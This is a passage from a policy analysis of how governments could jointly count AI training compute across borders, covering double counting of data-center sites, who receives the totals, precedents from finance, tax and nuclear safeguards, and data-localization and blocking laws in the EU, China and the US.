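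The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP. For number formats other than 16-bit, inspectors would count the operations both as they are and converted into 16-bit operations, then use the higher figure. If they convert by the number of bits, as the draft does for chip capacity, 6 units of 8-bit work equal 3 units of 16-bit work, so the count stays at 6. But 6 units of 32-bit work equal 12, so the count is 12. The Commission would record 6 in both cases because it counts every operation equally. Two governments could therefore follow their own rules correctly and report different figures for the same run.

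*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for AI companies to use their internal records to prove that they have moved computing away from making models more capable. Each company would log every job with its chip type, its GPU-hours (the number of graphics chips multiplied by the hours used), the time it ran and, for research jobs, links to any other jobs it started. The company would convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sort them by purpose and estimate how much of its computing sat idle. It would then publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion ratios, and an outside auditor would check it. In the paper's invented example, 64 percent of the computing goes to capabilities research, 19 percent goes to serving customers and 7 percent is idle.

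Those percentages are less sensitive to the choice of unit than a FLOP total. If a company overrates all its chips by a tenth, its shares stay the same but its total rises by a tenth. An international scheme would need the hours behind the percentages and the same ratios from everyone for converting chips to H100-equivalents. If the Emirati operator rated a chip at 2 H100-equivalents and the American operator rated the same chip at 2.5, the Emirati figure would be a fifth too low by the American scale. Publishing the ratios would at least let someone notice the difference and redo the sum.

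Scher and colleagues' fixed definition therefore suits a cross-border total better, but Dean and Larsen's logs would supply more of the detail needed to apply it. Dean and Larsen worry especially that companies might use outside computing to get around the disclosure, and want each company to state explicitly that it hasn't. Operators' reports would be one way to check that statement.

No scale based on arithmetic speed captures everything a chip can do. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also considers memory and communication between chips when comparing how well chips run finished models. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that one operation can do more useful work on some chip designs than on others. These limitations matter more for judging what a developer could build with its chips than for checking a legal limit in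 FLOP.

### When two governments report the same site

In the three-country example, Norway could report the 3 units at the Norwegian site as the host state, and the United States could report the same 3 units as the operator's home state. If both do so, the figures are:

| Government | What it reports | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | The site on its territory | 3 |
| United States | Both sites of the American operator | 4 + 3 = 7 |
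| United Arab Emirates | The site on its territory | 5 |
| Sum | | 15 |

The developer used only 12 units. With a threshold of 10, the mistake doesn't affect the result, since both 12 and 15 are above it. But if the developer had used 2 units in the Emirates instead of 5, the true total would be 9 and the reported total 12, and the governments would wrongly conclude that the developer had crossed the threshold.

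It is just as easy for both countries to leave the site out. Norway might expect the United States to count it because the operator is American, while the United States expects Norway to count it because the building is there. The governments would then add 4 and 5 to get 9, and would miss a run of 12 units.

Secret sharing makes either mistake harder to find, because nobody can see that the American 7 includes the Norwegian 3. The governments have to either agree on who reports what before they split the figures into shares, or attach something to each report that reveals a duplicate.

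Subletting can cause double counting even within one country. At Narvik, Nscale could report Microsoft as its customer, and Microsoft could report OpenAI as the user of the same chips. Anyone adding up all the customers' hours would count the hours on those chips twice. One solution is to have only the company that deals directly with the final user file a report.

### Removing the duplicate

No known published proposal for AI compute settles which government should report a site. The three remedies compared here are inferred from the example.

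The simplest rule is to count only by location. Norway reports 3 units, the United States 4 and the Emirates 5, for the correct total of 12. A building's address usually shows which country it is in, though chips can move. Nvidia has a tool for checking where its chips are, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which may not be enough near a border. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a system's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, so the American operator would have to give the Norwegian government its customers' names and hours. If Norway stayed out of the scheme, its 3 units would be missing from the total, even though the United States could have demanded a report on them.

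A shared register would avoid that loss by assigning each site to exactly one government. The host state could report the site's computing if it belongs to the scheme, and otherwise the operator's home state could. The members would need a list of sites and operators, which some governments may not want to share for security reasons. A register of individual chips would also account for equipment that moves, but it would reveal more about each site and need constant updating.

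The third remedy is to give each job an identifying code. Norway and the United States would both report the 3 units under the same code, and the scheme would leave one entry out of the total. This keeps both governments' records, so officials can investigate if one government reports 3 and the other reports 4. The American operator would have to report its sites separately, because a combined figure of 7 can't match Norway's 3. The code could be a random number that reveals nothing about the developer, but whoever matched the codes could still see how many jobs there were and which governments had reported each one.

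Each code would also need to cover only one job at one site during one stretch of time. If a single code covered a whole training run that used chips in Norway and the Emirates at the same time, the 3 and the 5 would look like duplicates, and the scheme would leave real computing out of the total. Dean and Larsen's logs record the time and the links between jobs, so they could be a starting point, but the operators in all three countries would have to divide the work the same way.

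These are the totals each rule would produce when the true figure is 12:

| Rule | All three countries take part | Norway stays out | The Emirates stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Location only | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Register, with the operator's home state as backup | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Job identifiers | 12 | 12 | 7 |

The register seems the best place to start. It gives the right total in as many cases as job identifiers do, without making every operator label its work the same way. Governments could add identifiers later for sites where two governments want to keep their own records.

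None of the three can recover the 5 units if the Emirates stay out, because both the site and its operator are then outside the scheme. They also cannot find a site that nobody has declared, because it has no entry in the register and no job codes to match. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for known ones, and look to whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies for help.

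## Who receives the total

A register that counts the Norwegian site once would give the right total, 12 units, but the three governments would still have to agree on who sees it. There are at least six ways to arrange this. With a limit of 10 units, each would tell the governments in the example the following:

| Arrangement | United States | Norway | UAE | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each host state sees only its own figure | 4 | 3 | 5 | Nothing |
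| The developer's home state receives everything and passes it on | 4, 3 and 5 | 4, 3 and 5, if the US sends them | 4, 3 and 5, if the US sends them | Nothing |
| A regional body receives its members' figures | 4 | 3 | 5 | A European body that Norway had joined learns 3 |
| An international agency receives everything | 4 | 3 | 5 | The agency learns 4, 3 and 5 |
| All member states receive the total | 12 | 12 | 12 | Nothing |
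| Members learn only whether the total exceeds the limit | "Over 10" | "Over 10" | "Over 10" | Nothing |

In every row, a government also knows whatever it can find out on its own. For example, the United States can ask its own company about the 3 units in Norway as well as the 4 at home. This knowledge matters a lot once anyone announces a total.

The first row roughly describes the current situation. The other five arrangements don't exist for AI compute, but governments have used versions of them for taxes, bank data and nuclear material.

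### Each host state keeps its own figure

Under the first arrangement, Norway would collect the American operator's report on the Norwegian site and keep it. Norway could send someone to count the chips and could fine the operator if the reported figure was false. The United States might object, but the site would still be on Norwegian soil. The drawback is that no government would have the total of 12 unless it asked each of the others for its share.

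Financial regulators were in this position after the 2008 financial crisis. An over-the-counter derivative is a private contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a debt. Banks had signed enormous numbers of these contracts, and regulators couldn't see how much each bank stood to lose if another failed. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that traders should report every such contract to a trade repository, a database that regulators can search. Five years later, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among those economies, counted 25 repositories running or announced in 11 jurisdictions, each covering part of the market (FSB 2014).

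The FSB's consultation paper *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (February 2014) compared three ways to combine data from different repositories. In the first, a central database would hold copies of all the records. In the second, the records would stay where they were, and a central index would fetch them when an authority asked. In the third, each authority would go on collecting raw data from the repositories and adding it up alone. The final study, published that September, stated a strong preference for either of the first two. The third was the only one available at the time, and it met only part of the authorities' needs.

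One reason for a central mechanism was to avoid double counting. The two parties to a contract may report it to repositories in different countries, so it appears twice, as the Norwegian 3 units did. If both records carry the same transaction code, the mechanism can drop one. Without a code, an analyst can look for records with the same parties, terms and time, and accept some errors. But once a repository has removed every name or added the contracts together, nobody can find the duplicates.

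The FSB described a compromise in which each company gets a pseudonym that stays the same across the dataset. An analyst can then add up one company's contracts without learning which company it is. This would work for compute too, but only if all operators used the same pseudonym for the same developer. If the American operator called the developer 1234 and the Emirati operator called it ABCD, the 7 and the 5 would seem to belong to two customers, each under the limit.

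The legal problems were worse. In Brazil, India, Russia and Turkey, repositories could send data only to national authorities. Privacy laws elsewhere protected the names of the parties, and some countries required a party's consent for every transaction. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, required a foreign regulator to make a promise before getting data from an American repository. It had to agree to pay any legal costs that the repository or the American regulators faced because of the data.

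Many foreign regulators couldn't make that promise. In the House debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Swap Data Repository and Clearinghouse Indemnification Correction Act of 2015* (2015), Representative Austin Scott said that indemnification doesn't exist in many foreign legal systems. Representative Maxine Waters added that other regulators had no authority to pay future legal expenses. The House had voted 420 to 2 for a similar repeal of the rule in the previous Congress, and both American regulators concerned supported the change.

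Even so, the rule lasted until December 4, 2015, when President Obama signed the FAST Act, a transportation law that also repealed it. In *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo on Enactment of the FAST Act*, Giancarlo (2015) wrote that the rule had been preventing international sharing of this data, and that regulators still lacked a full view of the market seven years after the crisis. Giancarlo sat on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which did not remove the requirement from its own regulations until June 2018.

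Even after the repeal, little data crossed borders. The FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) surveyed the repositories, and some said they allowed foreign authorities access. Only a minority of those had given a foreign authority direct access, and some had never received a request. The EU offered direct access to countries with their own repositories only under a formal international agreement, and no country had sought access on those terms. For WatersTechnology's *Will there ever be one TR to rule them all?*, a journalist asked eight people about the chances of a single global repository, and the consensus was "Not a hope in hell!" The central mechanism the FSB studied doesn't appear to exist today either.

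A compute scheme could move faster, because it would involve far fewer companies and much simpler figures. But a single condition held up the derivatives data for five years, even though almost everyone wanted to remove it. Asking each government separately also quickly becomes unmanageable, since three countries need six one-way agreements to share everything with each other and twenty need 380.

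### The developer's home state passes it on

Tax authorities went further with separate agreements than financial regulators did, by having one government collect the whole report first. A multinational group with revenue of at least 750 million euros must file a country-by-country report, which breaks down its revenue, profit, taxes, employees and tangible assets by country. *European Union* (2022), a guide from the tax publisher IBFD, explains that the parent company generally files the report with its home tax authority. That authority then sends it to the other countries where the group does business, if it has an exchange relationship with them.

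For compute, the American developer would report a table of 4, 3 and 5 units to an American agency, which would send it to Norway and the Emirates. All three governments would then know the total and the breakdown. France would not receive the table because the developer had no computing there.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the tax scheme. According to its latest available count, in *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025), more than 120 jurisdictions had passed laws requiring the reports, and more than 4,900 exchange relationships were in place, up from about 4,450 seven months earlier. The first exchanges took place in June 2018.

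Those 4,900 relationships still leave large gaps. If each of 120 jurisdictions sent reports to all the others, there would be 14,280 one-way relationships. The public list in OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information* shows each direction separately, and some relationships run only one way. If the 4,900 figure also counts each direction separately, about a third of the possible relationships exist. Many of the missing ones may be between countries with few multinationals in common, so the share of useful relationships that exist is probably higher.

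To receive reports, a country must require consistent reports from its own companies, keep the reports it receives confidential, and use them appropriately. Appropriate use means that officials may use a report to decide which companies to examine, but may not recalculate a company's taxes from the report alone. Members check each other's compliance with these conditions every year, and OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026) covered 142 jurisdictions in the ninth round.

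A similar rule would suit compute reports. For example, an American agency could use an Emirati figure to open an inquiry into an American developer, but not to help an American data center company win customers from the Emirati operator. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a government that misused a figure in trade talks would be unlikely to say where it got the figure.

Errors are easier to catch under this arrangement than under the others. Norway can compare the 3 with its own records and the Emirates can compare the 5, so between them the three governments can check every figure in the table. The developer's home state is also well placed to act, because its courts have jurisdiction over the company. But it may not want to, because it gains the most from the developer's success. Since the report goes to the home state first, it can also keep the figures from the other governments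 by not collecting the report or not sending it on.

Under the tax scheme, if the parent's home country doesn't require a report, other countries may demand one from the group's local company. They may also do so when an agreed exchange breaks down, which the OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024) calls systemic failure. This backup would work less well for compute. A developer that only rents chips in Norway may have no Norwegian company, and the operator there doesn't know what the developer used in the Emirates.

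The tax scheme also depends on earlier agreements between countries. When the OECD published its plan for sharing the reports, Tax Research UK's *OECD fails to deliver country-by-country reporting as required by the G8* (2015) objected that many developing countries had no treaty through which a parent company's government could send them the reports. The United States negotiates its exchanges one country at a time. It had agreements with 20 countries by August 2017, according to International Tax Review's *Should US multinationals expect their CbC data to remain confidential?* A compute scheme built this way would presumably start among allies and only later, if at all, reach the pairs of countries that trust each other least.

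### A regional body

Under the 1957 treaty of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, companies that run nuclear installations keep records of their nuclear material and send them directly to a regional body, the European Commission. They have to tell their own government what they sent, but they don't need its permission.

The Commission has its own inspectors. If someone tries to keep them out, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the treaty gives the president three days to decide. For serious violations, the Commission can even take nuclear material away. A member state therefore has little power to block the Commission on civilian material, though the treaty exempts material meant for defense.

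That is more authority over private companies than any other body considered here has, but it would cover too little of the world's compute. None of the three countries in the example belongs to the EU. Even if Norway joined a European compute scheme, the regional body would receive reports on only 3 of the 12 units. The EU has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute, so it couldn't produce a meaningful total from reports by operators on its territory. The Commission's existing rule covers more, because under it developers report a model's training compute wherever the training took place.

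A regional body can also have just two members. Argentina and Brazil both ran secret nuclear programs under military governments, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, to account for all nuclear material in both countries. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. Each country also appoints two of the four members of the agency's governing commission, so neither can outvote the other. If one seriously breaches the agreement, the other may suspend or end it and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

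ABACC is closer than Euratom to what the United States and China would need, because neither country would have to accept a higher authority. However, either side can block a decision, and the main penalty is to walk away. Argentina and Brazil also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, check the same material and draw its own conclusions. This gives other governments some protection if the two countries overlooked each other's violations.

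The inspectors don't need to see everything. At its Resende enrichment plant, Brazil hid parts of its centrifuges behind panels while inspectors accounted for the uranium going in and out. Counting chip-hours without looking at the model would be similar in principle. But if only two countries take part, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. A two-member scheme therefore only makes sense if both are willing to show each other their figures.

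### An international agency

Under the model agreement the IAEA has used for its main safeguards system since the early 1970s, each government keeps national accounts of its nuclear material and reports changes to the agency within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened. Inspectors then compare the accounts with what they find at the sites.

The agency is not allowed to pass this information to other states. It can give specific details to its Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states, but only as far as the agency needs to in order to do its job. It can publish summary figures if the Board decides it should and the states concerned agree.

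In the compute example, an agency with the same rules would learn the 4, the 3, the 5 and the total of 12. It could compare reports from different countries and notice that the same site appeared in two of them. The United States would learn nothing about the Emirati site unless the matter reached the governing board, where an American representative would probably have a seat. The agency's files would also be an attractive target for spies.

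The agency would have to rely on governments to act. If a country breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board can report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006 after a vote of 27 to 3. No single country can veto a Board decision, but any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a decision there, including the United States and China, where most of the world's AI compute is.

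*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a way to give an AI agency more leverage. Data centers would send usage reports to auditors in their own country, an international agency would monitor the national systems, and countries without a certified system couldn't import advanced chips. The import restriction would give a host state such as the Emirates a strong reason to take part, but it would put much less pressure on the United States, which designs the chips, or China, which is developing substitutes.

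The usage reports in Belfield's proposal would be detailed but anonymized. If the operators deleted customers' names, the auditors could see how busy each site was but couldn't add up one developer's use across operators. To do that, they would need shared pseudonyms like those the FSB described for derivatives.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, considers a different kind of report, in which a developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The operator supplying the chips would check the notification before granting access, so both the operator and the recipient would know about the run in advance. But a developer could avoid the notification by splitting the run among operators, so someone would also have to add up the smaller rentals. Scher and colleagues' draft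 treaty also provides for an international technical body.

There is a precedent for pooling confidential figures about private companies. In March 2013 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, opened a data hub on the largest international banks. National supervisors collect the figures from banks based in their countries, check them as well as they can and pass them to the hub. The FSB paper describes weekly data on each bank's 50 largest exposures, meaning the amounts it could lose if particular borrowers or trading partners failed.

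Supervisors and central banks from ten jurisdictions had joined the hub by early 2014. A jurisdiction could see others' confidential data only if it contributed its own, and could use others' data only for agreed purposes such as supervision. The hub sent standard reports to all members. If a member wanted more, the hub needed written consent from the authorities that had supplied the data.

This would be fairly easy to apply to compute. The three governments could receive a standard report each quarter, and the Emirates could refuse an American request for a monthly breakdown. That veto would probably make the Emirates more willing to join, but it would also let them block an investigation just when the details mattered. A scheme could avoid this by not requiring consent once a developer was over the limit.

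### All member states receive the same information

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but the organization preparing for it, the CTBTO, already runs most of the monitoring system. Stations around the world record earthquakes, underwater sounds, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactivity. They send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which gives every member state access to the raw data and the centre's analysis. The member states, not the centre, decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

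Equal access to the data makes it hard for one powerful country to control the evidence. A government that distrusts the analysis can hire its own seismologists and repeat it from the raw data. Once the treaty is in force, a member will be able to request an inspection on another's territory, and the inspection will need 30 votes in a council of 51.

If every member of a compute scheme received only the total, 12, they would also have equal access, but they couldn't repeat the calculation. Norway could confirm only that it had reported 3. To check the total, it would need all the operators' reports. These reveal much more about a country than seismic readings, which are mostly about the ground, because they give other governments information about data centers' customers and spare capacity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly warns that basic information such as location or computing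 capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information.

A country can also cut off its part of the data. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped transmitting. The members could see this because they know where each station is. In a compute scheme with a register of sites, a missing report from a listed site would be just as obvious. But if the members received only a total, whoever added up the reports would have to tell them that one was missing.

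### What a total gives away

The subtraction that gives the United States the Emirati figure works less well for the other two governments:

| Government | What it already knows | What it learns from the total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7, from its own company | The Emirati site supplied 5 |
| Norway | 3 | The other two countries supplied 9 together |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | The other two countries supplied 7 together |

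The United States gets an exact figure because it was missing only one part of the total. But if Norway tells the Emirates about its 3 units, the Emirates can subtract to find the American figure of 4. Even perfect encryption of the reports can't prevent this once a country has the total.

In this example, the American government could also have asked the developer for the Emirati figure, since the developer is American, so the total would mainly give it an independent check on the developer's answer. The Emirates would lose more if the developer were French. The United States could not then ask for the figure as the company's home state, but it could still subtract its own operator's 7 from the total to get the French company's figure for the Emirates.

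One customer's 5 units don't reveal how busy the Emirati site is. But if the scheme published totals for all of the site's large customers, and all their other computing was with American operators, the United States could subtract the American portion from each customer's total and add up the results. It would then know almost the whole workload of the site, which is what the Emirates wanted to hide.

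The total can also reveal a new member's figure. If only the United States and the Emirates take part at first, the total is 9. If Norway joins the next quarter and nothing else changes, the total rises to 12, and every member can guess that Norway supplied 3.

Larger groups offer better protection as long as no government knows nearly all the figures. A group of twenty countries would offer little protection if an American agency could get the figures for nineteen of them from American operators. Statistical offices face this problem when they publish sales figures for an industry with two or three companies, and they often withhold the total. FSB noted that anonymous data can reveal who made a trade when a market has few participants. The market for frontier AI compute has very few participants, so a rule against publishing totals for small groups might leave no totals to publish.

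Rounding would be an easy but partial remedy. If the scheme rounded to the nearest 5 units, it would announce 10 instead of 12. The United States would know only that the true total was between 7.5 and 12.5, which puts the Emirati figure between 0.5 and 5.5. But nobody could tell whether the developer had exceeded the limit of 10, which everyone needed to know.

### Answering only yes or no

The scheme could instead announce only whether the total was over 10. Similarly, the IAEA each year publishes its conclusions on whether countries' nuclear material remained in peaceful use, but not the detailed accounts behind them.

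The United States would learn from a yes only that the Emirati figure is more than 3, but how much an answer reveals depends on how close the American figure is to the limit. If American operators had supplied 11 units, the answer would be yes whatever the Emirati figure was, and the United States would learn nothing. If they had supplied 9.9, a yes would mean that the developer had almost certainly used the Emirati site, and a no would mean that it had used practically none of it.

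Repeated answers reveal more. Suppose the question each quarter is whether the total exceeds 10 units, and the Emirati figure stays at 5 for two quarters. In the first, the American company supplies 4 units and the answer is no, so the Emirati figure can't be more than 6. In the second, the American company supplies 6 and the answer is yes, so the Emirati figure must be more than 4. A government willing to submit false figures could choose them to narrow the range deliberately. Each well-chosen figure would halve the range, so four answers would narrow a range of 16 units down to 1.

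The members could reduce the damage by allowing one answer per period, setting the limit in advance and requiring everyone to commit to their figures before the calculation. Smaller changes would still leak out over the years, so a yes-or-no answer makes subtraction much less precise but does not entirely prevent it.

A yes-or-no answer is also harder to check than a total. Counting the Norwegian site twice or assuming a different utilization rate can change the answer without anyone seeing a suspicious number. A "no" alone also wouldn't show how close the total was to the limit. A third answer, such as "between 8 and 12," would identify the doubtful cases but reveal a little more about the total.

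A yes answer would still be useful to a government with power over the developer. The United States could order the company to produce its own records for all three sites and explain what the chips had done. The Emirates could question their operator, and a country where the developer sells its model could ask for an explanation before allowing the next release. None of them could base a fine on the size of the excess, because 10.1 units and 100 units would produce the same answer. They also couldn't tell from the answer alone whether the developer had used the hours to train a model or serve customers.

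It would make sense to treat a yes the way the tax authorities treat their reports, as grounds for an inquiry and not as proof. The developer knows its own total and could defend itself by showing that someone had counted the Norwegian site twice. If the answer were no and every listed site had reported, it would be reasonable to leave the developer alone for now.

Two of the arrangements could be combined. An international agency would receive the breakdown, remove duplicates and check it at the sites, while the member states would receive only a yes or no. The United States then couldn't work out the Emirati figure by subtraction, and the agency could still find mistakes. This resembles what the IAEA already does, but it requires the United States, the Emirates and perhaps China to trust the agency's staff and computers with everyone's figures.

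The members could use an encrypted calculation to produce the total without anyone seeing the breakdown, but they would then have to decide who may unlock the total. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version that uses a security feature of recent chips to run code all sides have reviewed and reveal only the result. It warns that this version is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount.

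In both versions, the members would have to agree beforehand on what happens if the answer is yes, for example that the developer must show its records to inspectors within 30 days. Otherwise, a government that has just learned that its leading company is over the limit would have a strong reason to argue about the procedure.

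## Data-localization and blocking laws on what leaves a country

Even after the members agree on who receives the total, an operator might break the law by sending in its figures. Data localization is a legal duty to keep certain data in a country, or a restriction on sending it abroad. A blocking law forbids companies from handing data to foreign authorities unless their own government approves or a treaty allows it. If the Emirates had a blocking law, for example, the Emirati operator might need permission from Abu Dhabi to report its 5 units to an American agency.

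Lawmakers wrote most of these laws with personal records, court evidence or state secrets in mind, so much depends on what a compute report contains. A short report might give only the developer's name, the site, the period and the number of units. A full log could add the usernames and network addresses of the engineers who started each job, as well as the settings of the software that runs the cluster. This is roughly how the main laws apply to the short report:

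| Law | Does it cover a short report? | Does encrypting or splitting the figure avoid it? | Can a foreign government receive the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law (GDPR), Article 48 | Only if the report identifies people | Possibly, for a holder who can't identify anyone | Yes, under a treaty or another ground in the GDPR |
| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Yes, if a cloud provider holds it in the EU | The text has no such exception | Yes, under a treaty or after legal checks |
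| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Yes, if the data is in mainland China | The text has no such exception | Yes, with official approval |
| China's rules on "important data" | Only if officials class it as important | The rules have no such exception | Yes, after a security assessment |
| US bulk-data rule | Normally not | No | Yes, and an international agreement would remove any doubt |
| State-secrecy laws | If the site or its use is secret | Normally not | Only with the government's authorization |

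### Foreign demands for European records

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court or authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The company may still be able to send the data on one of the GDPR's other grounds. Norway also applies the GDPR, so an American demand for the Norwegian site's full log would raise this problem because the log contains usernames. The operator could avoid Article 48 by deleting everything that points to an individual engineer. Company names could stay, since they aren't personal data.

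It would then run into a different blocking law. Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), better known as the Data Act, has a chapter on foreign government access to the non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Under the first paragraph of Article 32, reproduced in Prighter's *Unlawful international governmental access and transfer of non-personal data*, providers must take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures" to prevent such access where it would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign order is again enforceable only under an international agreement. (The Data Act reaches Norway only through the agreement that ties Norway to the EU's single market. The example assumes that Norway applies it.)

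If there is no agreement and obeying the order might conflict with European law, an operator can obey only if the foreign legal system requires the authority to give reasons and show that the demand is proportionate and specific, for instance by linking it to a suspected offense. A court there must also be able to review the operator's objections and take account of the interests that European law protects. An order made while investigating one developer for hiding a training run might meet these conditions, but a standing demand for quarterly reports from every operator probably wouldn't, because it isn't linked to any suspicion.

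The conflict with European law could come from trade-secret protection, since a developer's use of rented chips may well be a trade secret. In *International governmental access to data*, Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, offers to help providers get opinions on such questions from the relevant national bodies. Even if the conditions are met, the provider must hand over only the minimum the request allows, which favors a single figure over a log.

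Article 32 doesn't affect transfers to private companies, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, which leaves a fairly large gap. The American operator's Norwegian subsidiary could send its billing records to headquarters for ordinary business reasons, and an American agency could then demand the copy in the United States. Many operators probably keep their billing records centrally anyway. The rule could also change. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks the amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 on a copy of the act.

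### What needs approval in China

China's rule is simpler and stricter. Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily translation, 2021) bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The article has no exception for technical or harmless data, so sharing even a single compute figure from a server in Shanghai with such a body would require approval.

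It is less clear which foreign bodies count. The Chinese term for law enforcement can include agencies that enforce economic regulations, so the US Commerce Department would probably qualify. An international technical agency without enforcement powers might not. When the law passed, it also did not say which authority grants approval or outline a procedure for getting it, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021). The firm noted that a violation could cost a company up to 1 million yuan, then about $156,000. The *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021) raises the maximum to 5 million yuan when the consequences are serious.

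China's rules on exporting important data apply whoever receives it. Important data is, roughly, data that could directly endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. The Cybersecurity Law (translated by Georgetown University's CSET, 2025) requires operators of critical infrastructure to store such data in mainland China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. Other companies also need an assessment to export important data. But under rules from 2024, a company doesn't have to treat its data as important for this purpose unless the authorities have told it the data is important or publicly classified the data that way.

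It isn't publicly known whether officials have classed data-center usage as important. They could easily do so, since the figures for a country's largest AI sites reveal a good deal about its capabilities. Letting foreign inspectors log in to a server in China wouldn't avoid the assessment, because the regulator's guidance treats access from abroad as an export.

An April 2026 regulation gave the Chinese government more ways to respond to foreign demands. According to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), it applies to foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organizations. The government can list foreign organizations that help carry out such measures. It can also forbid people and companies in China to send data to the listed organizations,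 according to *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定* by 郑, 应 and colleagues (2026).

The Chinese government has already used the regulation against demands for information. In May 2026 the Ministry of Justice and other agencies found that the EU had acted improperly in a foreign-subsidies investigation by asking for "broad, unnecessary" information held in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *2026年中国反制裁制度最新进展* (2026). A Shenzhen government bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), reports a similar finding in August about the EU's investigation of the retailer JD.com. If an American agency demanded logs from Chinese data centers on its own authority, the Chinese government would likely object on the same grounds.

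Collecting the information without asking the government could also be risky. Another regulation from April 2026 lets officials act against people who gather supply-chain information in China in violation of its rules, according to the law firm 汉坤 (2026). The regulation might cover an agency that hired a consultant to find out how many chips a Chinese operator had bought.

### Whether China's draft AI export controls reach compute logs

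On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover putting restricted models on computers abroad but not giving foreign users access through an online interface. In 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said the general test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The controls do not cover products made with the technology.

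Nobody can learn how to build a cluster from a count of chip-hours, so the short report seems safe. A full log is less clearly safe. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes the cluster controls as aimed at systems with at least 10,000 AI chips, with conditions on fast connections between chips, recovery from failures during training, and the scheduling of communication. Detailed logs from such a cluster could reveal some of these methods. According to 荣, transferring the source code of the cluster's management software would require a license, and inspectors might well want to see that code to check that it records the hours correctly.

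The ministries already require exporters to register the listed technologies while the proposal is pending. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (商务部、科技部, 2026) covers three situations: transferring ownership of a technology, licensing it for use abroad, and a change that puts its owner under foreign control. Sending a compute figure to an agency is not one of them, though the commerce ministry can add other situations by notice. The comment period ended on November 15, and no final list is known to have followed.

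The draft might also make Chinese officials better informed about training compute. It would restrict a large model's core technology if the model met any one of its criteria, and one criterion is using at least 10^26 FLOP in training, the same threshold as in the three-country example. A Chinese developer that wanted to license a closed model abroad would have to know whether the model had passed that threshold, and officials would have a reason to ask.

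### When American law covers encrypted data

The US Justice Department's bulk-data rule is meant to keep rival states from getting sensitive personal data about Americans and some government-related data. All parts of the rule have been in force since October 6, 2025 (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, *Act before the notice arrives*, 2026). CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries of concern as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. A compute report to Norway or the Emirates wouldn't trigger the rule directly, but one to a scheme that included China might.

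Even then, the short report contains no sensitive personal data. The rule is more likely to cover a full log, because it includes certain combinations of identifiers, such as a network address linked to contact details. But the threshold for these is 100,000 Americans, far more people than start training jobs at any developer. A log of customers' chatbot sessions could exceed it. The rule also applies mainly to commercial dealings such as data sales and supplier contracts, and the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) exempts transfers that federal law or an international agreement authorizes.

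The rule matters more as an example of how lawmakers may treat encryption. Its definition, quoted in CustomsMobile's *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025), covers data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted." If a rule worded like this applied to a compute reporting scheme, encrypting the reports wouldn't exempt them. Encryption can still help a company comply, since the rule allows some supplier, employment and investment agreements if the company meets security requirements. The accepted methods for meeting them include encryption and computing on data without revealing it.

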